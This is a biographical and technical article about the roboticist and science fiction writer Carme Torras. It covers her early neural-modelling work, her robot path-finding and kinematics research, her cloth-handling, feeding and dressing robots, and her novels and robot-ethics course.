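# Carme Torras, roboticist and writer on robot ethics

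## Training and the move from brain models to robotics

Carme Torras Genís (Barcelona, 1956) is a roboticist and science fiction writer. She is a research professor of the Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas (CSIC), Spain's national research council, and works at the Institut de Robòtica i Informàtica Industrial (IRI), a Barcelona institute that CSIC runs jointly with the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC). Roboticists know her for machines that handle cloth and help people dress and eat. Her Catalan novel *La mutació sentimental* (2008) is known among teachers of ethics. MIT Press published it in English as *The Vestigial Heart* in 2018, with materials for a university course.

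Assistive robotics develops robots that help people with everyday tasks they cannot do alone, such as dressing or eating. Torras defines a social robot as an autonomous, embodied, artificially intelligent agent that communicates with people to provide a service in a social setting. Torras (2018) gives receptionists, museum guides and playmates as examples in *Aprenentatge automàtic en xarxes i robots*, a speech on machine learning in networks and robots. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word roboethics in 2002 for the ethics of how people design, study, sell and use robots, which covers questions such as whether a nursing home ought to buy a feeding robot. Machine ethics deals with the machine's own conduct and how to make it follow moral rules or values, for example what the feeding robot should do when a patient turns away from the spoon. In practice the terms are used more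 loosely. The *Roboethics* page on IRI's website includes machine ethics in a wider sense of roboethics, along with speculative questions such as robots' rights.

### Mathematics, philosophy and a crayfish

Torras graduated in mathematics from the Universitat de Barcelona in 1978. She had also enrolled in philosophy and humanities at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, where, according to the science magazine Mètode, she studied for several years. In an interview for the city of Barcelona, she said that having to choose between mathematics and the humanities "was a trauma" (Pou, 2024, *Carme Torras*).

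Torras's first job, in 1978 and 1979, was as a systems analyst at Texas Instruments in Spain. While there, she read books on artificial intelligence. The one that stood out was *Brains, Machines and Mathematics* by Michael Arbib, a professor at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst, and she wrote him a very long letter about it. As she recalls in PAL Robotics' *Professor Torras talks with us*, he replied by inviting her to take a master's degree in computer science with a specialisation in brain theory. She studied in Amherst on a Fulbright scholarship from 1979 to 1981, and Arbib supervised her thesis.

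Torras wanted to know how a brain acquires knowledge, and she chose to study the crayfish. She told Barcelona City Council that she modelled its nervous system with neurologists from the Ramón y Cajal Hospital in Madrid, and that very few neurons are enough to model learning at both the physical and the chemical level. Learning in a mammal involves too many cells to follow one by one, but in a crayfish a physiologist can record from a single cell, stimulate it, and compare the recording with the output of an equation that describes that cell.

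Torras's published model starts from a single pacemaker neuron, a cell that fires at regular intervals without outside input, rather than from the whole nervous system of a crayfish. When an experimenter sends such a cell pulses at a steady rate, the cell may fall into step with them, for example by firing once for every pulse or once for every two, which physiologists call entrainment. Whether this happens depends on when in the cell's cycle each pulse arrives. A graph called the phase response curve shows how much a pulse at any given moment advances or delays the next firing. Torras hypothesized that some pacemaker neurons go further and adjust their own firing rate to the frequency of the stimulation, and in that sense learn it.

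Torras wrote a learning rule for the cell, simulated it, and found that the simulated cell behaved much like real ones in the crayfish and in *Aplysia*, a sea slug. She also analysed the phase response curve and found that the rule tends to favour simple ratios between pulses and firings. The agreement with the animals was qualitative, which makes the mechanism plausible, but a different one could produce the same firing pattern.

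Torras took her doctorate in computer science at UPC in 1984 and turned the thesis into a monograph, *Temporal-Pattern Learning in Neural Models*, the next year. She had begun the work in Amherst and finished it in Barcelona. Most of the project aimed to narrow the gap between a single cell that picks up a beat and an animal that learns a rhythm. Nobody doubts that animals learn rhythms, she writes, but the mechanisms proposed for it were still conjectures. She reviews those proposals and puts forward her own, in which neurons code the frequency of a stimulus directly in electrical form. She then connects model neurons into a network and varies the connections, the settings inside each neuron, the initial state and the stimulation to see how each affects learning.

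### Ferraté's offer

She could find no place in Spain to continue her research. Experimenters worked on small animals, computer scientists worked on computers, and she saw no way to link the two. She tried the Cajal Institute in Madrid but found it too technical. She also lacked the laboratory the work required. She told Pou that multidisciplinary research is still very hard to do, although everyone praises it.

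The way out came from Gabriel Ferraté, who had founded the Institut de Cibernètica, a joint centre of CSIC and UPC. He wanted to open a line of research in robotics and told Torras that he could hire her if she got it started. (The English text of the 2024 interview calls Ferraté the "parish priest" of UPC. He was its rector; Catalan uses the same word for both.)

The dates in *Curriculum Vitae* (Torras Genís, 2023) suggest a long overlap between her work on brain models and on robotics, although in interviews the move sounds like a clean break. She became a research assistant at the Institut de Cibernètica in 1981 and joined her first robotics project, on perception systems, in 1982, two years before she finished her doctorate on neurons. From 1984 she took part in a project with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State on assembly robots that work from sensors and visual instruction.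 In 1986 she, Ferraté and five colleagues published a book on industrial robotics, and in 1987 she was still writing journal papers on neural entrainment.

She left the assistant's post in 1986 and spent a year as associate professor of systems engineering and automatic control at UPC. CSIC hired her as a scientific researcher in 1987 and made her a research professor in 1991, the post she has held since.

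By Torras's account, the Institut de Cibernètica was the earlier form of today's IRI, which dates from 1995. IRI has four lines of research: robot kinematics and design, mobile robots, automatic control, and perception and manipulation, which is hers. She has led a research group there since 1997. PAL Robotics, which makes some of the robots she uses, describes it as a group on assistive robotics and artificial intelligence from that year on, but that focus came later. The Catalan government's 1997 grants went to a group called "Robotics and Control", and the first project on helping people dress came only in 2015. By early 2024 the group had 65 people.

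### Networks that steer and recalibrate robots

The best early example of Torras's work with neural networks in robotics is a path-finding system she built with her doctoral student José del R. Millán. The task is to get a robot from a start to a goal without hitting anything. Exact geometric methods can solve it, but their computing time grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the robot can move. Faster methods based on rules of thumb may miss a path that exists. *A Reinforcement Connectionist Approach to Robot Path Finding in Non-Maze-Like Environments* (Millán and Torras, 1992) proposed combining a planner with a neural network. The planner would reason about the map and set intermediate goals where the route is complicated. The network would learn, by trial and error, the reflex-like responses the robot needs to move between those goals.

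They tested the idea in simulation. The robot was a point in a square room ten units wide, with three round obstacles and a goal near one corner. The network received only five numbers about the room. One was the pull of the goal, which falls off exponentially with distance. The other four summed up the push of the obstacles, one for each quadrant around the straight line from the robot to the goal. Because the number of inputs stays the same regardless of the number of obstacles, what the network learns in one room may work in another. The network output two numbers giving the next step relative to that same line.

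After each step the robot received a score *z* between −1 and 1. Reaching the goal scored 1 and a collision −1; anything else fell in between, depending on how close the robot was to the goal and how much room it had left around it. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the score, and the useful signal was the difference between what happened and what the critic had expected:

*h* = *z* − *b*

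where *b* is the prediction. The program then changed each connection weight by α*he*. Here α sets the speed of learning and *e* measures how much that connection had contributed to the step. A step that turned out better than expected became more likely, and a disappointing one less so.

The robot had to experiment to learn, so the network drew each step at random from a normal distribution around its current best guess. The distribution was wider when *h* had recently been large, so the robot searched more widely after its predictions had been wrong. This alone settled down too slowly, so Millán and Torras added their main refinement. Once the robot had found an acceptable path, which among other things had to be less than 1.5 times the straight-line distance, the program switched the randomness off. It then adjusted the weights only after complete paths, and looked for a path under 1.15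 times that distance that also stayed farther from obstacles. If it found none in 500 attempts, it switched the randomness back on.

Millán and Torras compared 25 versions of the learning rule. They report that the finished path-finder learned quickly, tolerated noise, carried over to new situations and coped with moving obstacles. As far as they knew, it was also the first reinforcement learning system to combine a critic with continuously varying actions, where earlier systems chose from a short list of moves. It was still a feasibility study, in which the robot was a point with no width or arm that could hit anything, and the obstacles were round, which is about the easiest shape to avoid.

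Torras's work first involved a real robot in the European project CONNY (1992–95), on robot control with neural networks. To move its hand to a given position, a robot arm must find the joint angles that put it there, a problem called inverse kinematics. The manufacturer builds a formula for this into the controller, but if a joint wears or a link bends, the formula no longer matches the arm and the hand misses its target. A technician can measure the arm again on Earth, but this is harder on a space station. *Self-calibration of a space robot* (Ruiz de Angulo and Torras, 1997) describes a way for the robot to recalibrate itself.

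Earlier researchers had trained neural networks to learn all of inverse kinematics from scratch. Vicente Ruiz de Angulo and Torras kept the manufacturer's formula, which is still nearly correct after minor damage, and had the network learn only the deviations from it. They also improved how the neurons cooperate, which made learning about a hundred times faster. After long trials in simulation, they installed the software on a commercial arm in a mock-up of a space station at Daimler-Benz Aerospace in Bremen. The results matched the simulations, but only in gentle tests, because of the risk of breaking the robot. Academia Europaea's *Carme Torras* lists this package as inverse kinematics software for a space robot, though the installation that she and Ruiz de Angulo report was on the ground.

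Learning speed mattered because the arm has to make a movement for every training example. In 2005, Ruiz de Angulo and Torras returned to the problem in *Speeding up the learning of robot kinematics through function decomposition*. Their method, which works for most industrial robots, splits the calculation into functions that each have half as many dimensions. For example, if a network needed ten examples along each dimension, learning one function of six dimensions would take a million movements, while learning two functions of three dimensions each would take two thousand.

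Torras Genís writes that she adapted the mechanisms by which nerves control movement to the way robots learn and plan theirs. That is a fair description of her motives, but her robots use little of the crayfish research directly, and neither the path-finder nor the space robot contains a pacemaker neuron. The path-finder's basic learning rule comes from work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who were developing it at the University of Massachusetts around the time Torras studied there. Amherst may therefore have influenced her robots more through its computer scientists than through the crayfish. She kept from Amherst the question of how a system changes itself through experience. In her 2018 speech, Torras distinguishes plasticity inside a cell from learning to connect a stimulus with a response. The robotic use she mentions for models of the cell is modest, generating the rhythm in which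 a legged robot moves its legs. She also repeats a warning from Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, that nature's best mechanism may be far from the best artificial one, as wheels show.

Working with algebraic geometers, she also applied her mathematics to parallel manipulators, in which several legs together carry one platform, as in many flight simulators. In certain positions, called singularities, the motors lose control of the platform. Papers from this work, published from 2006 to 2009, describe where singularities occur and how to avoid them.

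By then her work had begun to move out of the factory. In the European project PACO-PLUS (2006–10), which involved up to nine research centres, a robot cleared a table and put the plates in the dishwasher. GARNICS (2010–13) aimed to develop a robot gardener that could take samples from plants in large plantations. Torras explained to Barcelona City Council that a kitchen robot, unlike one on an assembly line, must not make sudden movements near people, and that non-experts must be able to teach it, for example by showing it how to beat an egg.

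## Robots that handle cloth and help people eat and dress

Through the European projects PACO-PLUS, GARNICS and IntellAct, Torras's group moved from assembly-line robotics to work in kitchens and with plants. It moved into care around 2014. Torras told Pou that technology was having more and more impact on people's lives and that she had begun to care about social issues. She saw an opportunity in cloth, because robots could help people who cannot dress themselves and could handle towels and sheets for hospitals. Her colleague Guillem Alenyà gives a research reason for the same choice. In AIhub's *Interview with Guillem Alenyà* (2021), he says that while he was working with Torras, they realised that researchers had largely overlooked textiles.

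Cloth is much harder for a robot to handle than a rigid object such as a plate. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, are enough for a program to work out where every point of the plate lies. A towel also changes shape as it creases, folds and hangs. In *Presente y futuro de los robots asistenciales*, her entry speech at Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering, Torras (2024) says the number of dimensions needed to describe cloth is potentially infinite. Pulling one corner can also change the shape at the far end, and folds hide much of the cloth from the camera.

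Robots commonly handled a garment by picking it up and dropping it until it happened to fall into a shape the software recognised, which is slow. Torras's group tried to get the robot to grasp the right place at the first attempt. One of its systems runs three neural networks in a row. The first identifies the garment, and the second and third each pick a point to hold it by. Holding the garment at both points brings it into a known shape.

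### CLOTHILDE

In CLOTHILDE (Cloth Manipulation Learning from Demonstrations), Torras tried to develop a theory of cloth manipulation. According to its *Presentation*, CLOTHILDE would combine machine learning with computational topology, which studies features of a shape that survive bending and stretching. People without technical training could then teach a robot to handle garments by showing it how.

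The European Research Council funded CLOTHILDE with an Advanced Grant of 2,499,149 euros, of which CSIC received almost 88% and UPC the rest. The project started on 1 January 2018, according to its *Administrative info* page. It was planned to last five years, but was extended by a year in 2021 and ended on 31 December 2023. *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the final report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists 84 published works and four finished doctoral theses. Not all of the output concerns cloth, and the publication list in CORDIS's *CLOTH manIpulation Learning from DEmonstrations* includes bachelor's theses, articles on ethics and studies of how customers respond to robot assistants.

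The team tried its methods on three tasks: folding cloth, putting an elastic cover on a mattress and helping people dress. The final report gives no success rates for these tasks, so the best evidence comes from papers on the separate parts.

The first part dealt with grasping. In *A Grasping-centered Analysis for Cloth Manipulation*, Borràs, Alenyà and Torras (2019) sorted the ways of holding cloth by whether each contact is a point, a line or a plane, counting contacts with the surroundings as well as with the hand. A robot that pinches the corner of a napkin between two fingertips has two point contacts, and the table under the rest of the napkin adds a plane. The scheme also helped with designing hands. A postdoctoral researcher hired for her work on robot hands built two cloth grippers with a 3D printer, a line of research that had not been part of the project's original plan.

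To plan a task, the robot also needs a cloth state, a description of how the cloth is lying that includes only what matters for the next move. *Encoding cloth manipulations using a graph of states and transitions* (2020) used five categories, including crumpled and semi-folded. These categories are easy to plan with but coarse, since cloths with different numbers of folds get the same label. In *A Representation of Cloth States*, Coltraro, Fontana and colleagues (2023) proposed a finer description, the dGLI coordinates, which a computer can calculate from the position of the cloth's border.

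### How dGLI coordinates describe a fold

The letters GLI stand for the Gauss linking integral, which measures how two curves wind around each other. For two rings lying apart it is 0, and for two neighbouring links of a chain it is 1 or −1, depending on the directions in which one follows them. If *x* runs along the first curve and *y* along the second, then

GLI = (1/4π) ∬ (*y* − *x*) · (*y*′ × *x*′) / |*y* − *x*|³ d*s* d*t*

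The border of a cloth in a computer is a chain of short straight segments, and for two segments *AB* and *CD* the integral simplifies to a product:

GLI = *V* × *I*

Here *V* is six times the volume of the tetrahedron with corners *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, with a plus or minus sign for its orientation. *I* is a positive number that grows as the segments come closer together. The integral is useless for a napkin on a table because all four points lie in one plane, so the tetrahedron has no volume and the result is zero however the napkin is folded.

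The solution of Coltraro and colleagues is to lift the end of each segment, *B* and *D*, by a tiny height ε, and to see how fast the integral changes:

dGLI = [GLI(*AB*\*, *CD*\*) − GLI(*AB*, *CD*)] / ε

*B*\* and *D*\* are the lifted points, and ε is about 10⁻⁸. The lift takes place only in the calculation. *A* and *C* have to stay where they are, because raising all four points would just move the flat figure upwards. Since the lift is vertical, sliding or turning the napkin on the table doesn't change the result.

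For flat segments, the rate at which *V* changes is the cross product of the arrow from *A* to *C* and the arrow from *B* to *D*. Suppose *A* = (0, 0) and *B* = (1, 0) lie on the near edge of a napkin, and *C* = (1, 3) and *D* = (0, 3) on the far edge. The arrows are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and their cross product is 1 × 3 − 3 × (−1) = 6. If the far edge is folded towards the near edge and stops 0.1 short of it, the product is 0.2. If it goes 0.1 too far, the product is −0.2. The sign shows which edge lies beyond the other, which matters when a robot is looking for something to grasp.

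For a rectangular cloth, Coltraro and colleagues use eight segments, the two next to each corner. These form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so 28 numbers describe the cloth. The description leaves out everything inside the border, based on a theorem that if cloth does not stretch, then under certain conditions only a finite number of surfaces fit a given border curve. The border therefore largely determines where the rest of the cloth can be.

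The method compares two cloths by ranking the 28 numbers of each from lowest to highest and checking how well the rankings agree, so the size of the cloth does not matter. In a test on 120 simulated napkins in 12 kinds of fold, it separated the kinds better than four other measures of shape. Coltraro and colleagues then photographed a real napkin with coloured stickers near its corners. The method made one mistake, taking a very slightly folded napkin for a flat one. They could not test folds tucked under the cloth, because those hid the stickers.

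In 2023, Borràs, Boix-Granell and colleagues gave the dGLI coordinates a harder test in *A Virtual Reality Framework For Fast Dataset Creation Applied to Cloth Manipulation*. People wearing virtual reality headsets folded a simulated cloth with hand controllers, so the researchers could record both human movements and the exact state of the cloth. They took 2,135 labelled moments from 104 of these simulations. They trained classifiers to identify the fold from the dGLI coordinates, from the points of the border or from an image of the border, and repeated the training 30 times on random splits of the data. They then tested the same classifiers, without retraining, on 720 more samples from 81 new simulations with the cloth moved and rotated.

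| Description of the cloth | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy after moving and rotating the cloth |
|---|---|---|
| dGLI coordinates | 98.5% | 88.3% |
| Border points | 97.2% | 60.3% |
| Image of the border | 90.7% | 16.0% |

On familiar data the dGLI coordinates were barely better than border points, and their advantage appeared only when the cloth moved. The comparison slightly favoured them, though, because Borràs and colleagues had subtracted the first border point from all the others, which cancels a shift but not a rotation, while the dGLI coordinates are by design unaffected by either. Turning every cloth to a standard angle first might have narrowed the gap. The 2023 comparison on simulated napkins did align the cloths for two of the rival measures, and dGLI still outperformed them, though by a smaller margin over the better one.

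The dGLI classifier still misclassified more than one in ten samples. Borràs and colleagues suspect that the errors come from folds in half, where the edges nearly coincide and a small shift changes the sign, as in the example above. The method is also hard to use in practice because it needs the whole border, and a camera cannot see all of the border on a real folded garment.

*CloSE* (2025), by Jay Kamat, Júlia Borràs and Torras, uses every segment of the cloth's border instead of only eight, which are sensitive to noise and may not represent the whole cloth. The method also works for cloths of different shapes. Getting the border from real images remains future work.

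### Simulation, learning and control

Cloth bends easily but hardly stretches. The CLOTHILDE simulator therefore treats a garment as a surface that can take any shape as long as lengths along it stay the same. It adds friction and collisions to the equations as further constraints. According to CORDIS, most other simulators are either too inaccurate or too slow for controlling a robot, and a robot trained in a poor simulation needs a lot of retraining on real cloth.

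In *The puzzle of endowing robots with cloth manipulation skills*, a talk from November 2025, Torras shows a simulated tank top of 1,676 triangles shaking on a hanger for 4.5 seconds. Its total area barely changes, which confirms that the virtual fabric does not stretch. The group separately checked whether it moves like real fabric by filming markers on actual cloth with a motion-capture system.

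The group teaches its robots through demonstration and practice. One robot learned to fold a polo shirt in mid-air with two arms, in a single movement and without letting go. A person first guides the arms through a rough version, which is imperfect partly because the arms resist. The robot then tries slight variations under an overhead camera, and a program scores how well each shirt is folded. As in Torras's 1992 path-finder, the score guides the search for a better movement. Two arms can vary a movement in far too many ways to try them all, so much of the group's work has gone into reducing the number of quantities the robot has to explore.

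Some tasks depend on force as well as on the path of the hand. To fit a cover over the corner of a mattress, the arm first moves freely, then holds firm in every direction, and finally only needs to push vertically. A method by Edoardo Caldarelli, Adrià Colomé and Torras lets a person also teach the robot how stiff to be at each stage. The robot repeats a demonstrated movement with deliberate disturbances, and the person corrects it when a disturbance makes it go wrong. Sensors on the person's arm and on the robot measure the correction, and the software infers the stiffness from these measurements. For fast movements, the group uses a controller that predicts from a model how the cloth will swing and chooses the robot's next motion accordingly.

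A stiff robot arm is accurate but dangerous to anyone next to it. The group worked out the friction in the seven joints of one of its arms so that it could follow a path precisely and still give way when pushed. The arm learned to put a scarf around a mannequin's neck. When a person then kept pushing it, the arm yielded and carried on with the task.

### Dressing, feeding and cognitive training

The group's work on dressing began in the European project I-DRESS, with robots that put shoes and a jacket on a person. Each person answers a few simple questions, and a program uses the answers to build a first model of their abilities and preferences, such as how fast the arm should move and how much the robot should talk. The program then adjusts the plan as the person reacts. Some of the systems for planning and carrying out a whole dressing task assume that the robot is already holding the garment,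 so they leave out much of what makes cloth difficult to handle.

Thirty people tried a prototype robot that put on their shoes, helped them into a jacket and fed them. The researchers randomly varied whether the robot followed each person's preferences. Torras reports that most participants noticed when it did and were more satisfied. Those who guessed wrongly whether it was following their preferences were also more satisfied when it was, so the effect did not depend on people knowing what they were supposed to like. The study supports personalisation, but it did not test whether the robot lets a disabled person get dressed at home.

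The feeding robot has come closest to ordinary care. *Autonomous user feeding by a Physically Assistive Robot* (Vila, 2019) describes an early laboratory version with depth cameras and a force sensor. Torras's team took the first steps towards a hospital version in October 2021, when it visited a Barcelona hospital that specialises in geriatric and palliative care (Barrué, 2021, *Visiting Parc Sanitari Pere Virgili*). About half of the hospital's patients need help eating. Staff are short of time at meals and ask relatives to help, but patients told the team they would rather see their families at a calmer moment.

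Barrué, Suárez and colleagues (2024), in *NYAM*, describe the resulting feeding robot. They added a camera to Obi, a commercial feeding arm, to find the face and detect an open mouth. A magnet holds the spoon, which comes off in a collision, and the arm stops if the force in its joints passes a limit. The hospital's ethics committee also required a stop button.

Torras told Pou that the pilot had shown that a robot needed to be able to switch from spoon to fork, wipe the patient's mouth with a napkin and offer a drink through a straw. People also wanted it to have a friendly face and to talk. The robot therefore begins by saying that it will speak but cannot understand replies, and that nobody should take it for a living being. In a talk at the Bankinter Innovation Foundation, Torras said that some patient associations had feared the experience would be dehumanising, and that the face helped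 win people over. Barrué and colleagues had already built the screen and the tool changer after design sessions with staff, but they did not evaluate the tool changer in the trial.

In the trial, nine patients each used the robot for an afternoon snack on five consecutive days. Three patients pressed a button for each spoonful, three controlled the arm by looking at it and opening their mouths, and three had a version that also spoke or moved to regain their attention. The robot prompted this last group for 57 of their 261 spoonfuls, and 39 of those 57 went to one easily distracted patient. Barrué and colleagues think the prompts are most promising for people with cognitive problems, who may forget that they are in the middle of a meal, but the hospital excluded people with dementia from the trial.

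In a later account of the same trial, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) are more reserved about the robot but still positive about how patients felt. They report 45 snacks without any coughing, vomiting or choking, and patients who enjoyed the experience and said it helped their autonomy. But the robot could manage only certain dairy desserts, and at first only skimmed yogurt. An engineer spent about 20 minutes calibrating it each day, and sometimes 45. The robot then took at least ten minutes to serve half to three quarters of a yogurt. The three versions made no noticeable difference to how the meals went. Seven or more people sometimes crowded into the room, so it is also hard to tell how much of the patients' pleasure came from the robot and how much from the company.

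The group developed its cognitive-training robot with Fundació ACE, a Barcelona foundation that treats Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. Patients there do exercises arranging tokens on a board, and one therapist may have more than ten patients. The plan was to give each patient a robot that offers encouragement and hints, while the therapist supervises them all at once.

The first version was too slow, because it commented only after the patient had put a token down. Patients tend to pick up a token, hesitate and look at the therapist's face for a sign. The team gave the robot a tablet with expressive eyes and put radio tags in the tokens, so that it could react as soon as someone picked one up. In 2021 more than 20 patients over 70 with mild cognitive impairment tried the robot. Torras reports very good results and complete acceptance by the patients. The pilot tested whether the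 robot could adapt to each person. It would take a longer study with a comparison group to find out whether training with it slows their decline.

### From pilots to everyday use

None of these robots appears to have reached routine use. In early 2024 Torras was still waiting for a company to commercialise the feeding robot, and Vallès-Peris and colleagues describe everyday use of such machines outside trials as limited. The pandemic had made the gap between research and use clear to Torras. Her group had prototypes that could feed and dress people, but hospitals were using robots that kept their distance, disinfecting rooms or reminding people to wear masks.

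Her group's response is LabORA, an open laboratory for assistive robotics. In January 2021, Alenyà described the idea as a place in Barcelona where researchers, companies, care workers and policymakers could evaluate such technology together. CSIC funded its construction, and an association of 14 organisations led by the Catalan government supports it. PTI+ Neuro-Aging's *AI Eat* lists the feeding robot as one of its joint projects. A regional grant to consolidate the laboratory began in January 2025. The group also has a 35-square-metre mock apartment at IRI, where it tests prototypes before patients use them.

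The work with cloth continues in SoftEnable, a European project that started in October 2022 and grew out of a collaboration with one of CLOTHILDE's outside advisers. It deals with hospital textiles and with meat and fish sold online, and the group is developing a gripper for it that opens sealed bags. IRI's *Carme Torras Genís* also lists MOMENTUM, which has been extending the cloth simulator since December 2024, and FlexCycle, which began in September 2025 and deals with recycling soft materials.

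The group had 61 people and some undergraduates according to the academy speech of February 2024, and 65 people according to the interview from the same month. By November 2025, Torras counted 59, including 11 permanent staff and 23 doctoral students.

*BiFold* (2025), by Oriol Barbany, Colomé and Torras, describes a model that takes a written instruction and the current state of the cloth and predicts how two robot arms should fold it. A follow-up the same year added information about the preceding steps. In 2026 Torras and three mathematicians published a method for reconstructing a surface from sample points using Morse theory, a branch of topology.

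## Fiction as a way to think about robots

Torras began reading science fiction at the age of nine and always wrote, though she didn't plan to publish. She told Pou that she was already a more or less recognised researcher when her science fiction started to appear. Her first novel, *Pedres de toc* (Columna, 2003), came out twelve years after CSIC made her a research professor. Pagès Editors published *La mutació sentimental* in 2008 and, according to Mètode, *Miracles perversos* in 2012. Males Herbes, another Catalan publisher, published her next two books.

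*Enxarxats* (2017), whose title means "networked", is a novel about social networks. Júlia, who works at an engineering school in Barcelona and misses the quiet of Brown University, keeps finding messages behind a spider icon on her office computer. Their anonymous writer is recruiting her for a secret mission. The themes Torras (2018) lists in *Social Networks and Robot Companions* include the persuasion methods of influencers, computer games meant to bring about social change, the emotional effects of too much time with mechanical companions, and an avatar that is made up of a person's posts and outlives that person. The novel won the Ictineu prize in 2018.

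*Estimades màquines* ("Dear machines", 2020) contains ten stories, four about today's machines, two about yesterday's and four about tomorrow's. In the first, a grandson takes his grandfather out of a care home to ride Barcelona's new Vallvidrera funicular. Years earlier they had measured the height of the climb with a spirit level, a tape measure and similar triangles, and got 158 metres, while the company's figure was 163. Now the grandson's GPS device shows 372 metres at the top and 208 at the bottom, a difference of 164, close to the company's figure. He leaves the device with his grandfather and asks him to map their favourite walks and write to him about what he finds. The device is a small example of what Torras wants from a machine, because it gives its owner something to do.

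### *La mutació sentimental*

Torras's best-known novel, *La mutació sentimental*, won the Manuel de Pedrolo prize for science fiction in 2007 and was published in 2008. According to its imprint page, Miquel Barceló chaired the jury. The novel also won an Ictineu prize in 2009, according to the CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. A Spanish translation followed in 2012, and Josephine Swarbrick's English translation, *The Vestigial Heart*, in 2018.

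The story is set in the early 22nd century. Celia is a thirteen-year-old from our time who went into cryogenic sleep because she had an incurable illness. Doctors have cured her and woken her so that a woman called Lu can adopt her. Everyone around her has a personal robot. Children grow up with artificial nannies and robot teachers, and learn to use search programs instead of thinking. Companies wipe their employees' memories to protect their intellectual property. Many human emotions have died out, but Celia still has them.

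This makes her valuable to two of the adults. Silvana, an "emotional masseuse", tries to help people recover lost sensations and looks for guidance in old books instead of technology. Leo, a bioengineer, sees Celia's feelings as research material. He is designing a "creativity prosthesis" for Doctor Craft, who owns the leading robotics company. According to the interview for Barcelona City Council, the prosthesis is part of a robot and is meant to challenge the user and stimulate their wits. The novel's ordinary robots save people the trouble of thinking, so the prosthesis represents a different idea of what a robot is for.

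The reviewer for Starburst, a science fiction magazine, called the book thoughtful and profound and liked that Torras was careful not to scaremonger. The prose was less successful: it is cool and distant, which suits the subject but takes a while to get used to, and the characters say exactly what they mean. This lack of subtext is a weakness in a novel, but it may be an advantage in a classroom, where a teacher needs scenes whose ethical problem students can spot quickly.

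### Do robots shape their users?

The novel draws on an argument that Torras has repeated for years. Its first premise, taken from the philosopher Robert C. Solomon, is that the relationships people build shape them in turn. In *Science-Fiction*, Torras (2020) calls this the novel's leitmotiv. The second premise is that people will form relationships with robots. In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, her 2024 review of the field, Torras writes that some bonding is inevitable whatever a robot looks like, and that people who know they are talking to a machine still tend to respond as if it had some kind of consciousness. If both premises hold, the robots we choose will partly shape what we become. A character in the novel warns that spoiled robots will make people spoiled and that robot slaves will make them tyrants.

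The difficult step in the argument is moving from people to machines. Solomon meant relationships with parents, teachers and friends, who have feelings of their own. Torras does not think robots can take part in relationships of this kind, and in a debate with the geographer Lydia Delicado Moratalla, *White and Cold as The North Pole and The South Pole* (2022), she fully agrees that machines are not relational. The argument can still hold, because it only requires the person to change, and someone who gives orders all day gets used to giving orders whether or not the recipient has feelings.

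But then it becomes an argument about habits, and Torras's evidence is mostly about lost skills. She told Mètode that nobody remembers telephone numbers any more, and Barcelona City Council that young researchers get such precise graphs and automatic answers from their computers that they often lose the physical sense of what they are doing. These observations are plausible, but forgetting phone numbers is a much smaller change than losing an emotion, which is what the novel is about.

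Torras concludes that companies will sell whatever they want to, so buyers need an opinion about which robots are good for them. Her example of a bad product is the Tamagotchi, a digital pet that children had to feed every day or it would die. In her view it gave them nothing and made them uselessly dependent. She contrasts it with the robots of the First Lego League, which children design and program in teams, learning some physics and mathematics on the way.

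### The robot nanny

Torras applies the argument most firmly to children. In 2010 she published a short article on Robbie, the robot nanny in a story by Isaac Asimov. She objects to such nannies because a child with a robot slave never has to negotiate, as children must when they play with each other. She also argues that we learn emotions by seeing them in others, so a child who plays only with a robot lacks the emotional feedback that produces empathy. She told Pou that a robot also has no life experience to pass on.

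The claim varies in strength. Few would dispute it for a child who plays *only* with a robot, but hardly any children do. In the debate with Delicado Moratalla, Torras speaks of an "excessive" relationship with robots in early childhood. This is closer to the decision parents will face, because their child will have a family and friends as well as a robot, and they will want to know how many hours a day are too many.

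Her 2024 review contains arguments on both sides. The psychologist Sherry Turkle points out that a robot's emotion may be simulated, but the feelings it evokes in people are real and sometimes strong. Others fear that easy attachment to a machine will make human relationships seem too much effort, which they call the "lotus eater" problem. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin, however, suggest that a robot could smile when children share their toys, look disappointed when they refuse, and steer a child towards playmates outside her usual group. Such a robot would teach some of the skills that Torras expects children to lose. Borenstein and Arkin think it could strengthen children's dislike of inequality, which develops between the ages of three and eight.

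The review's bibliography lists 100 works, but Torras describes no study that followed children with robot companions over several years and measured their empathy. Her claim is therefore a hypothesis, and she treats it as one when she invokes the precautionary principle, which calls for care before harm is fully established. She applies the principle even more strongly to robot playmates than to sex robots, the main subject of Delicado Moratalla's research.

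Torras designs her own robots to look no more human than their tasks require. Her group's cognitive-training robot has a cartoon face that can't be mistaken for a therapist's, and the designers avoided long eyelashes so that it would not seem female. For the same reason, the feeding robot begins by announcing that it is not a living being.

### A course built on the novel

Torras used to mention the novel at the end of her talks. After one of them, a woman from MIT Press asked whether she would write teaching materials if the press had it translated. The result is a teacher's guide and 100 slides, free to instructors, for a course on the ethics of social robotics and AI. The course covers the design of the "perfect" assistant, robots' appearance and simulated emotions, robots at work, robots in education, automatic decisions and human freedom, and responsibility for the morals that people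 program into machines. Each of the six parts starts with scenes from the novel and some academic background, then gives four questions with hints for discussion.

Torras uses fiction partly because technology students often find philosophical texts too abstract. Fiction also suits her view that no single ethical theory can deal with every problem in robotics. She follows Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen in combining general principles with guidelines drawn from specific situations. Few of the situations she worries about exist yet, so a novelist has to invent them. Suppose a robot comforts a lonely patient by pretending to be fond of her. Someone who counts only benefits may approve, while someone who holds that deception is always wrong will not. A scene gives students the details they need to argue about it, such as what the patient believes and who else visits her.

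Universities, mainly in Spain and the United States, have used the materials in engineering, philosophy and business degrees, and Pagès Editors offers a version for secondary schools. Torras and Ludescher (2023) turned a 2021 tutorial into a chapter, *Writing science fiction as an inspiration for AI research and ethics dissemination*, which includes the audience's questions.

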